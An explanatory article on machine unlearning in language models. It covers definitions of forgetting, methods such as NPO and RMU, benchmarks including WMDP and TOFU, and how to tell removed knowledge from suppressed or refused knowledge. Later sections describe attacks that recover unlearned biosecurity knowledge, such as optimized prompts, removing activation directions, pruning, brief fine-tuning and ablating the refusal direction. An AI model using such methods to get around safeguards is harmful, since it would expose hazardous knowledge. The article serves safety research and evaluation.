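# What it means for a language model to forget: behavioural and knowledge-level targets for unlearning

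## What does it mean for a language model to forget a topic?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose something it learned, without training a new model from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and most of the early work responded to a legal need. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", and a company may receive a deletion request after it has trained a model on the person's data. Researchers now also use the term for removing copyrighted novels, facts about public figures, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In language models, the target is often a whole topic, and success is hard to define.

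A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. After "The Eiffel Tower stands in", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and share the rest among thousands of other tokens. The numbers that fix these probabilities, the weights, usually run into the billions. Training sets them by repeating one step: take a piece of text, look at the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, and shift the weights slightly so that those probabilities rise. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, training lowers the loss

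$$\ell(x,\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before the $i$-th. A token with probability 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Each training step changes many weights at once, and those weights also help to predict text on other subjects, so training does nothing to confine a fact to one place. A model also learns the same fact from many sources, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower from encyclopedias, travel blogs, news reports and school quizzes, and each source pushes the weights slightly in the same direction. Removing one fact therefore tends to disturb related ones. In *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a model made to forget some invented authors gave much worse answers about other invented authors, somewhat worse answers about real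 authors, and almost unchanged answers about general world facts.

A developer gives an unlearning method examples of what to remove, called the forget set. A second collection, the retain set, represents what the model should keep. The forget set differs from the target knowledge, which is the fact, topic, text or skill the model is meant to lose. Most of the difficulty in defining forgetting comes from this difference.

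Under the classical definition, unlearning succeeds if the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training algorithm $A$ produces from data $D$, and let $S$ be the forget set, so that the retrained reference is $A(D \setminus S)$. Neel and colleagues made this precise in 2021 by requiring that, for every set of possible weights, the probability that unlearning lands in that set be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does, plus a small $\delta$, and that the same hold with unlearning and retraining exchanged.

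The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. It fits the case it came from rather well. Maini and colleagues describe a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A model retrained without that article has no source for the facts about that person. They are less sure about presidents and pop stars, who appear throughout the training data, and ask "what does it even mean to forget them?"

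### Untraining and unlearning

Suppose 50,000 training documents mention that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and an engineer finds 200 of them and puts them in the forget set. The retrained reference is still trained on the other 49,800 and answers "Paris" as readily as before. Under the classical definition, the engineer should therefore leave the model unchanged.

Even a thorough search can miss documents that teach a topic without naming it, and researchers who start from someone else's pretrained model usually do not know what it was trained on. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the forget sets in such work may not even be part of the training data. It argues that the field has been using "unlearning" to refer to two different problems.

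They base the distinction between untraining and unlearning on the textbook difference between training and learning. Training lowers a model's error on a finite set of examples, while learning lowers its error on the wider population those examples came from. Untraining therefore reverses the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set, which is what the classical definition describes. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, starts from the same examples but targets everything of the same kind.

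Their Definition 4.1 runs as follows. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be the complete set of examples in $D$ that capture a behaviour or concept $B$, and let the forget set $S$ contain some representative examples from it. An algorithm $U$ unlearns $B$ if

$$U(A(D), S, D) \;\approx\; A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

where $\approx$ means "indistinguishable in distribution". The algorithm receives only $S$ as its sample of the concept, yet the result has to match a model that trained without any of $S^{\text{full}}$. If the forget set already contains every example of the concept, untraining and unlearning come to the same thing.

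The paper illustrates this with a drawing of a small dataset of shapes, all of which the original model classifies correctly. The forget set holds two circles and one star. Perfect untraining matches a model retrained without these three. That model still has plenty of circles to learn from, so it gets the two missing circles right, but it has fewer stars and gets the missing star wrong. Perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star" gives a model that misclassifies every circle and star in the dataset and handles the other shapes as before. The drawing assumes that a model with no experience of circles or stars would get all of them wrong. A real language model can often guess from what it has learned about related subjects, so the true reference would probably get some answers right.

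A quantity that Feldman introduced in 2020, the memorization score, accounts for the different fates of the star and the circles. For a training example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ it is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big) - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

or the chance that a model gets the example right after training on it, minus the chance that it gets it right anyway. A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" scores high, because no model would give that answer unless it had trained on that very photograph. One travel blog that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris scores close to zero. Untraining the blog changes nothing, while unlearning the fact that the blog states would require a large change to the model.

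Some experimental evidence suggests that methods for one problem do not automatically work on the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a complete list of the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when given only part of the list.

As the paper acknowledges, Definition 4.1 does not uniquely specify the behaviour to be lost when the forget set is only part of $S^{\text{full}}$. Two circles and a star fit "circle or star", but they may fit "shape with a small area" equally well. Two hundred pages about the Eiffel Tower fit the tower itself, the landmarks of Paris, wrought-iron construction, and tourist attractions in general. Someone has to specify which of these the model should forget, either in words or by choosing retain examples that lie just outside the intended topic. The paper calls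 its definition a sketch and restricts it to concepts that trace back to a well-defined part of the training data.

Even once the topic is settled, $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$ will stay hypothetical for a large model, because building it would require finding every relevant document and paying to pretrain again. A close match on test scores is a weak substitute. In their March 2026 survey, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning*, Xu, Du and colleagues warn that a model can come close to the reference without being equivalent to it, and that a model with similar accuracy can still leak knowledge of the forget set.

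### Four targets

In practice, then, people who want a model to forget a topic test for something more modest than Definition 4.1. Most of what they test for falls under four targets:

1. Never-learned behaviour: the model responds to the topic as a model would that had never learned it, wrong guesses included.
2. Inability to produce: the model does not give out the target knowledge when someone asks for it in the ordinary way.
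3. Resistance to elicitation: the target knowledge stays out of reach whatever inputs a determined user chooses, as long as the weights stay the same.
4. Resistance to relearning: further training does not bring the target knowledge back more easily than it would teach it to a model that never had it.

Elicitation and relearning need separate tests because they require different kinds of access. Anyone who can chat with a model can attempt elicitation, but relearning requires either the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own texts). Xu and colleagues list the two as separate checks on robustness. They also include a check on models whose weights are stored at lower precision and another that prompts a model to reason step by step.

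An invented case shows how the targets differ. A model has been trained on many web pages about a composer, Edda Lorne, and answers "Tartu" when asked where she was born. A developer tries three methods to make it forget her.

With the first method, the model answers "I do not know" when asked where Lorne was born, so it meets the target of inability to produce. But when a user has it continue a biographical sentence, it writes "Tartu", so it fails to resist elicitation. With the second method, the model produces jumbled words whenever Lorne's name comes up, however a user phrases the request. It resists elicitation but lacks never-learned behaviour, since a model that had never learned about Lorne would write fluent sentences about her, most of them false.

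With the third method, the model writes fluent but false sentences, and no rephrasing gets it to say "Tartu". But after brief fine-tuning on a few pages about Lorne's operas and teachers, none of which mentions her birthplace, it says "Tartu" again. A model that had never read about Lorne could not have learned the town's name from those pages, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

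The third outcome is a case of suppression, because the model's outputs no longer showed the target knowledge but its weights still held it. Removal means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge in a form that makes it easier to recover than to learn from scratch. Whether suppression counts as unlearning is disputed. Of the four targets, resistance to relearning gives the most direct evidence of whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, because the other three concern only what the model does with its current weights.

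### How the common methods work

Most methods fine-tune the original model on two terms at once. Xu and colleagues give the usual form:

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\,\ell(x,\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in S_r}\,\ell(x,\theta)$$

where $S_r$ is the retain set, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the retain set gets. The main difference between methods lies in the term for the forget set.

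Gradient ascent uses the first term as it stands. Ordinary training lowers the loss by gradient descent, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, in the hope of roughly undoing what training did there. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The quantity to minimize is then

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in S}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

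As the probability of the forgotten text approaches zero, its logarithm heads towards minus infinity, so pushing the probability lower always improves the training objective. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyse a toy classifier and find that each step still moves the weights about as far as before, long after the classifier has stopped giving the forgotten answer. In a language model, the same drift ends in what they call catastrophic collapse, in which general performance drops quickly and the output turns to gibberish. A retain term slows the damage, but in their experiments it did not prevent the collapse.

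Negative preference optimization (NPO) is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose. It derives from preference optimization, a way of training on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. NPO treats each text in the forget set as the worse answer of a pair and leaves out the better one. With $p_0$ for the original model, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in S}\,\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

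The added 1 inside the logarithm supplies the missing floor: as $p_\theta$ goes to zero, the loss goes to zero and stays there. The gradient is the gradient of $L_{\text{GA}}$ with each example multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_0^{\beta}}$$

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the model gives the text less and less probability. With $\beta = 1$, a text whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value gets a weight of about 0.18, so NPO mostly stops pushing on what has already gone. As $\beta$ approaches zero the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent and only with its logarithm under NPO.

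Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model and leaves output probabilities out of the loss. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, its activation vector. RMU picks one layer and draws one random direction $u$, which then stays fixed. On forget texts it drags the activations towards that direction, stretched by a factor $c$. On retain texts it holds the activations where the original model had them:

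$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\,\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in S_r}\,\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, $h_\theta(t)$ and $h_0(t)$ are the activations of token $t$ in the altered and the original model, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Later layers then receive a vector that carries little information about the text, so they have little from which to build a sensible answer. Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, worked better as the retain set than the texts first collected for RMU, which came from ordinary biology and computing and were close to the hazardous material. Retain texts too close to the topic risked teaching it again. However, a general retain set does not mark where the topic ends, and the forget set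 leaves that boundary open too.

Refusal tuning teaches the model to decline. Maini and colleagues take each question in the forget set, replace its answer with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer", and train on the result together with the retain set:

$$L_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S_r}\,\ell(x,\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{x \in S^{\text{IDK}}}\,\ell(x,\theta)$$

where $S^{\text{IDK}}$ is the forget set with its new answers. Both terms are ordinary training losses. The true answer becomes less likely after these questions only because "I do not know" has taken its place, and no term acts on the fact as it might come up elsewhere. Refusal, in the sense of declining to answer whatever the model knows, is the direct aim of the method. Maini and colleagues themselves ask how anyone could tell, from a model that always abstains on a subject, whether the information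 is still in it. Refusals can also spill over. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to plead ignorance on commonsense questions too. They consider that tolerable if the purpose is only to block unwanted content, and unsatisfactory if the model is supposed to resemble one that never learned the material.

All four losses are computed on particular texts, so whether the model forgets the rest of the topic depends on how the effect generalizes, and it may not generalize far. Triantafillou and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that gradient ascent and NPO can shift probability from the forgotten wording to paraphrases of it, so that the model stops producing the sentence but still produces its content. None of the losses contains a term for elicitation or relearning either, so any resistance to them after such training is a by-product.

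### What the benchmarks ask a model to forget

Four benchmarks supply most of the forget sets and test questions in the research on these methods.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed of the field. TOFU consists of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, all written by GPT-4. A model first learns all the pairs through fine-tuning. The forget set then covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the others. A model fine-tuned on the retain set alone serves as the retrained reference.

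The final version of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, which stand in for hazardous knowledge that nobody would want to publish. The questions are used only for testing. The forget set consists of papers and other documents from the field, and the retain set is Wikitext. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup.

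In *MUSE* (2024), the material to be unlearned is either a collection of news articles or a book series. GPT-4 wrote the knowledge questions from excerpts of these texts. It was instructed to write questions that could not be answered from common knowledge alone, and to make each answer a short phrase copied from the excerpt.

*RWKU* (2024) uses 200 famous people from Wikipedia as unlearning targets. Widely used models already contain a good deal of information about them. It tests the target knowledge with 13,131 probes, which include fill-in-the-blank items, direct questions and adversarial prompts. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep.

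TOFU uses invented people to control exactly how the knowledge gets into the model, which makes it practical to compare against a true reference, a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. WMDP and RWKU deal with knowledge that models picked up in pretraining, from documents that nobody has listed. They therefore can't provide such a reference, and anyone who uses them has to choose another standard of comparison.

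## What can an unlearned model be compared with when no retrained copy exists?

A retrained reference would show how far a model's score on the target knowledge ought to fall. Zero is usually too low a target, because a model that never learned a fact still gets some questions about it right. It can guess the correct letter on a four-option test or infer facts from a person's name. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained several models on web text that contained none of its synthetic biographies. Given only a name, these models produced the right nationality for some of the people.

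Open-ended questions have the same problem. Maini and colleagues grade TOFU answers partly by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that the model's answer repeats in the same order. They asked GPT-4 for detailed, self-contained answers, which tend to repeat the question. Suppose the true answer is "Edda Lorne was born in Tartu". A model that was never trained on text about the composer and writes "Edda Lorne was born in Riga" matches five words out of six and scores 83%.

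Any forgetting score needs a floor, the score of a model that never learned the target knowledge. *Position* (2026) objects to the field's loose use of the term "machine unlearning" and calls for every paper that claims unlearning to name its reference model. When retraining is impractical, it calls for the strongest reasonable proxy.

### Chance level

The simplest substitute for a retrained copy is chance accuracy on a multiple-choice test, which is 25% with four options. It requires no second model, so anyone can use it with WMDP. But it assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge picks at random, and such a model can often infer the answer from the wording of the options.

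In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for such clues in the 1,273 biosecurity questions of WMDP. Always picking the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46%. Three large models that saw the four options without the question scored between 50% and 55%. Those models know a good deal of biology and can use it to reject false statements, so their scores probably overstate the floor.

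Models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on data without the topic scored about 40% on the full set of questions. They scored at chance (25%) only on a version in which the model rates each option separately. So 25% can be a fair floor only if the format stops the model from comparing the options.

### The recovery score

Once there is a floor, the recovery score puts any test or attack on a common scale:

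$$R = \frac{s_{\text{test}} - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{test}}$ is the model's score under the test or attack, $s_{\text{original}}$ is its score before unlearning, and $s_{\text{floor}}$ is the score of the never-trained baseline. A value of 0% means the model scores the same as the baseline, and 100% means it scores the same as it did before unlearning.

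In an invented example, the original model scores 64% on a four-option test and the unlearned model scores 30%. An attack then raises the unlearned model's score to 60%. One evaluator uses chance, 25%, as the floor. Another uses the 40% scored by an otherwise identical model that was never trained on the topic.

| Floor | Unlearned model (30%) | After the attack (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, 25% | 5/39 = 13% | 35/39 = 90% |
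| Never-trained twin, 40% | −10/24 = −42% | 20/24 = 83% |

Both evaluators conclude that the attack brought most of the knowledge back, but they disagree about the model before the attack. The evaluator using the chance floor finds that it had come close to ideal forgetting, with 13% of the knowledge left, while the one using the twin's floor finds that it scored well below the level expected from ignorance.

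A negative score means the method did something other than return the model to a state of not knowing. The model may have lost the ability to handle such questions at all, in which case it guesses more or less at random and scores near 25%. It may have lost neighbouring knowledge that the twin uses to rule out bad options. Or the training may have pushed it away from the correct answers in particular. An accuracy well below 25% would point to this last cause, because a model can't reliably avoid the right answer without some information about which answer is right. At 30%, the evaluator needs further evidence, such as accuracy on unrelated four-option questions and whether the model keeps choosing the same letter. Under the standard in *Position*, unlearning should not suppress a capability that the reference model has.

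The attack raised accuracy by 30 points, but the unlearned model had started 10 points below the twin, so the first 10 points only brought it up to the twin's level. That part of the gain may reflect a repaired ability to answer questions rather than recovered target knowledge.

The recovery score also magnifies noise when the original model's score is close to the floor. On a test of 500 questions, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about two points, which becomes about five points of recovery score with the chance floor and nearly nine with the twin's floor.

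### Invented facts and an untaught twin

Researchers can create a retrained copy for comparison by inventing the facts the model learns. In TOFU, this copy is fine-tuned only on the fictional authors to be retained, and its score on the forget set is the floor for the unlearned model's score.

The method depends on invented facts that the twin can't predict. In a trial run with 50 invented authors, Maini and colleagues found that GPT-4 had placed most birth years between 1970 and 1980 and had often used words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "tides" in book titles. For the final version, they set details such as each author's birthplace, birth year and genre in advance, and took title words from a database of real books.

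Some regularities remained in TOFU's data, and *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the retain authors alone may teach a model something about the forget authors. The twin still works as a floor for the unlearned model, because it trained on the same retain authors and its score includes anything it learned from them about the forget authors. If someone fine-tunes the unlearned model again on retain authors and its score on the forget set rises, the rise could be recovered knowledge or a new inference from the retain authors. To tell these apart, the evaluator can give the twin the same extra training and use its new score as the floor.

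*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes two more drawbacks. Any further training tends to erode what a model learned in earlier fine-tuning (catastrophic forgetting), so a drop in the score may have little to do with the unlearning method. Fine-tuning on a small synthetic dataset can also damage a model's answers to real questions before unlearning begins, which makes it hard to tell how much damage the unlearning adds. Fine-tuning the taught model on unrelated text for the same number of steps, as a control, would help with the first problem by showing how much the model forgets without unlearning.

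*Behemoth* (2026) avoids fine-tuning. It trains small models on artificial sentences whose grammar and distribution of facts the researchers specify in full. Because the models are small, repeating the training with and without a given fact takes little compute. However, they have little in common with models trained on web text, so the findings may not carry over to those models.

### Models whose data end before an event

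For recent events, an older model can provide the floor. If a model's training data end in 2023, they don't contain the result of a 2024 election. The model may still guess that the incumbent won, and the floor should include such guesses.

An older model can serve as the comparison only for knowledge that first appeared after a known date, which rules out most of biology and every classic novel. The older model also lacks everything else written in the later period, and it often differs in size and training method. If it does worse than the unlearned model on questions about an election, the reason may be that its training data never mentioned one of the candidates.

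Researchers ran into a similar problem when trying to detect which texts a model had trained on. In the WikiMIA benchmark, Wikipedia articles from before a model's cut-off date were counted as training texts and later articles as unseen. As Wei and colleagues recount, other researchers then showed that clues such as the dates in the articles were enough to separate the two groups, so a method could score well without detecting any memorization.

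### The Hubble models

Wei and colleagues built Hubble, a set of openly released language models, to remove such differences. The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion weights), two amounts of training text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the text. The "standard" models train on a filtered collection of English web pages. The "perturbed" models train on the same pages in nearly the same order, with extra documents inserted between them. The extra documents include passages from books, Wikipedia articles, biographies, court cases, chat logs and benchmark questions.

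The researchers randomly assigned each extra text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the extra texts, so that the counts would be accurate. The insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one, and the perturbed models did no worse on general tests.

The random assignment gives two floors. One is the score of the standard model, which never trained on the extra texts. The other is the perturbed model's score on the texts that appeared zero times in its training data. The two floors differ slightly. Perturbed models give unseen biographies a higher probability than standard models do, because they have learned the template from the other biographies.

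A twin never trained on the texts can also test the measuring method. Wei and colleagues ran four methods for detecting training texts on the standard 8-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained on the texts in question. The methods scored between about 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. On the perturbed twin, they scored between about 0.95 and 1 for texts with 256 copies in the training data.

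Some of the Hubble models forgot without any unlearning method. In six further runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers confined the extra texts to one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. In intermediate checkpoints, memorization rose while the copies were arriving, peaked once they stopped, and then decayed, even for texts with 256 copies. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than the ordinary perturbed model did. Models also memorized texts less when the same number of copies appeared among 500 billion training tokens rather than 100 billion.

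Wei and colleagues then tried three unlearning methods on the largest perturbed model. RMU and representation rerouting work on a model's internal activations, while SatImp retrains all the weights. The forget set was half of the texts with 256 copies, either book passages or biographies. The other half served as close neighbours that the model should keep. The unlearned model was meant to match the standard model on the forget set and the perturbed model everywhere else.

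No method reached it with any of the settings tried. All moved the model towards the standard one on the forget set but made it worse on the neighbours and on unseen texts. SatImp came closest. Using the neighbours instead of Wikitext as the retain set did not change the pattern, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

The target is slightly too strict for the biographies. A model retrained without the forget set would still have trained on the remaining biographies and learned their template. Its score should therefore be close to the perturbed model's score on unseen biographies, which is a little higher than the standard model's. That small gap doesn't explain the damage to the neighbours.

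Hubble provides a real floor for knowledge from pretraining, but at a modest scale. Its largest training set is one thirtieth the size of the 15-trillion-token set used for Llama 3, an older commercial model. Most of the inserted texts are also repeated word for word, whereas a fact on the web appears in many wordings. When the researchers inserted paraphrases of the biographies instead, the 8-billion-parameter model revealed personal details more readily to someone who knew only the person's name.

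### Are invented facts too easy to unlearn?

One objection to TOFU and similar benchmarks is that a fact added in a final round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one from pretraining. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on two models that take both images and text. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning. They then applied NPO with the same settings to both kinds. Performance collapsed on the invented items within the first pass through the forget set but declined much more slowly on the real ones.

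They also give a theoretical argument. Let $\gamma$ be how far the score on the target has to fall, and let the cost be the resulting drop on concepts the model should keep. For pretraining knowledge, under their assumptions,

$$\text{cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} \;>\; 0$$

where $K$, $\mu$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants from the proof. The squared term dominates as $\gamma$ grows, so the minimum cost rises faster than the amount of forgetting. For fine-tuned knowledge the cost can be zero, because the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning.

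The second half of the argument applies less well to TOFU, because restoring the weights from before fine-tuning would also erase the retain authors, whom the model learned in the same fine-tuning. Even if some set of weights would remove the target knowledge without harming the rest, gradient ascent or NPO may not find it.

Evidence from text-only models mostly agrees. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compared celebrities with invented people in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that knowledge of the invented people, added by fine-tuning, was more vulnerable to unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), an attack recovered less than 35% of fine-tuned birthdays after two unlearning methods, but a large share after a third, RMU.

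The vulnerability extends to facts the model should keep. In the Llama 2 comparison, three of the five methods damaged knowledge of the other invented people more than the remaining non-target knowledge. In TOFU, forgetting some invented authors damaged knowledge of other invented authors most and general world facts least. Similarity to the forget set may explain part of that pattern, and the Llama 2 result suggests that the rest may be because the model learned the invented authors last.

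Invented facts enter training late, and they also have few links to anything else the model knows. None of these comparisons separates the effects of these two properties. The Hubble runs that insert the same texts early or late in training could help, but Wei and colleagues tried unlearning only on their largest core model.

Failure on a benchmark built on fine-tuned facts is therefore more informative than success. A method that can't remove an invented author without harming the model's knowledge of the others has failed under favourable conditions, but one that succeeds still has to pass a test on pretraining knowledge. *PULSE* (2025) argues for such a test in models that handle images, and covers both celebrities the model already knew and facts added by fine-tuning. Unless someone pretrains a second model without the target data, the test has to use one of the weaker proxies to estimate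 how a model that never learned the facts would score.

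## How does removing knowledge differ from refusing or suppressing it?

Suppose a model used to answer "Tartu" when asked where the invented composer Edda Lorne was born, but no longer does. The fact may be gone from its weights, or the model may have learned to decline, name another town or write nonsense. A filter may also have blocked the question. A test that only counts correct answers can give all these cases the same score.

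The table covers the five kinds of intervention that *Position* separates from unlearning proper, and adds removal.

| Method | What changes | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model prefers "I do not know" for certain questions | It declines, yet gives the right option the highest probability on a multiple-choice test |
| Likelihood suppression | Particular wordings become less probable | It fails on the wording used in training but answers a paraphrase or a fragment |
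| Obfuscation of representations | Activations on the topic carry little usable information | It writes incoherent text on the topic, and cancelling the disturbance brings the answers back |
| Editing | A new answer takes the place of the old one | It gives the same false answer with confidence, however someone asks |
| Filtering | Nothing in the weights; a separate component screens or alters inputs or outputs | The original score returns in full once the filter is off |
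| Removal | The weights no longer hold the knowledge in a form that makes it easier to recover | It behaves like a never-trained model under all of these tests and relearns no faster |

Every method in the table except removal can end in suppression, not just likelihood suppression. *SoK* describes a model that, after gradient ascent, gave wrong answers to full questions about the TOFU authors but the right answer to part of one of them.

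The survey also describes a sign of suppression inside the model. Before unlearning, questions about the authors to be forgotten, the authors to be kept, and authors the model had never seen all produced similar activations. Afterwards, the activations for the kept and unseen authors were still close together, but those for the forgotten authors were far from both. If the model had lost its knowledge of the forgotten authors, their activations should have resembled those for the unseen ones. Apparently the model still recognized the forgotten authors, and this recognition triggered the failure. When the researchers put a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question, the model did worse on the ordinary one too.

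The categories overlap in practice. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took methods for correcting facts and gave them a refusal as the "corrected" answer. These methods edit the weights, but the result is a refusal, so it can't be distinguished from ordinary refusal training by the outputs alone. On 40 factual questions, one such method, AlphaEdit, reduced the word overlap between a Llama 2 model's answers and the true ones to 0.08. On the questions it was meant to keep, the overlap was 0.69, compared with 0.82 on the whole dataset before editing. Gradient ascent scored zero on both groups, so it had broken the model. AlphaEdit did much worse on facts that the model had learned from fine-tuning, where overlap on the kept questions fell to 0.25.

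Filtering is the most clearly distinct from removing knowledge, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) excluded a filter that distorts prompts on the forbidden topic before the model processes them. The filter had outperformed other methods, but the hazardous knowledge was still in the model. *SoK* makes a similar point about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Anyone who receives the two parts separately can discard the add-on and recover the original model.

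Researchers disagree about how to classify particular methods. *Position* classifies NPO as likelihood suppression, *SoK* lists it among the methods intended for removal, and *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) treats it as obfuscation.

### Unlearning and safety training under the same attacks

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous questions, but users keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that get around those refusals. Unlearning is meant to protect better by removing the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak has nothing to extract. Łucki and colleagues tested whether it does by attacking unlearned models and a safety-trained model in the same ways.

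All of their models started from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. For RMU they used a publicly available checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), and they trained the NPO model themselves with an added retain term. They compared these with a model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method of safety training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions for this training from the WMDP documents. The better answer was a refusal on hazardous topics and the correct answer on harmless ones, with the other option serving as the worse answer.

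They scored the models on WMDP's biosecurity questions by taking whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability, so they got an answer even from a model that would have refused in conversation. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Accuracy on the biosecurity questions | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
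| Optimized text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Without an attack, the three models look almost the same. RMU lost more of its protection than refusal training did under every attack except reading the intermediate layers. RMU's fine-tuning result is especially hard to reconcile with removal, because ten examples that exclude the hazardous material could hardly have taught the model so much of it. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

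NPO held up better than refusal training against every attack in the table. Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in this result, but the estimate of how much NPO removed depends on the floor used. After fine-tuning on the ten examples, NPO's recovery score is 70% if the floor is chance. It is 52% if the floor is roughly 40%, the level O'Brien and colleagues measured in models pretrained without the topic. The second score is only a rough guide because its floor comes from different models.

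NPO also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, from 58.1% to 52.1%. The attack, which removes directions from the model's activations, lowered the score further to 45.6%. Some of NPO's apparent resistance may therefore come from the attack damaging the model, which would make remaining knowledge harder to detect.

The paper concludes that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. There is strong evidence that most of the knowledge stayed in the weights after RMU. The broader claim rests on two unlearning methods and one fairly small model. The DPO model had also learned to refuse questions on the WMDP topics rather than harmful requests in general. The attackers could change the weights and had access to the original model, while the developers of RMU had assumed an attacker who could only send inputs.

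However, the optimized text works through the input alone, so the researchers needed the weights only to find it. But it doesn't necessarily restore a useful assistant. Some of the texts led the RMU model to give fluent but often wrong answers, and the ones that recovered the most accuracy did not always restore its ability to hold a conversation.

### Is the knowledge behind the refusal mechanism?

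If unlearned models are vulnerable to the same attacks as safety-trained ones, perhaps unlearning just teaches them to refuse. Researchers can test this fairly directly, because earlier research found that refusal in several chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. Removing that direction makes a model answer requests it would normally decline, so it should also bring back any knowledge that only a refusal was hiding.

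A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 tested whether removing the refusal direction would restore knowledge in six unlearned checkpoints of Llama 3 8B, which scored 73.2% on the biosecurity questions before unlearning. Only one checkpoint, made with a variant of RMU, had a refusal direction clean enough for a proper test. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions didn't recover, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

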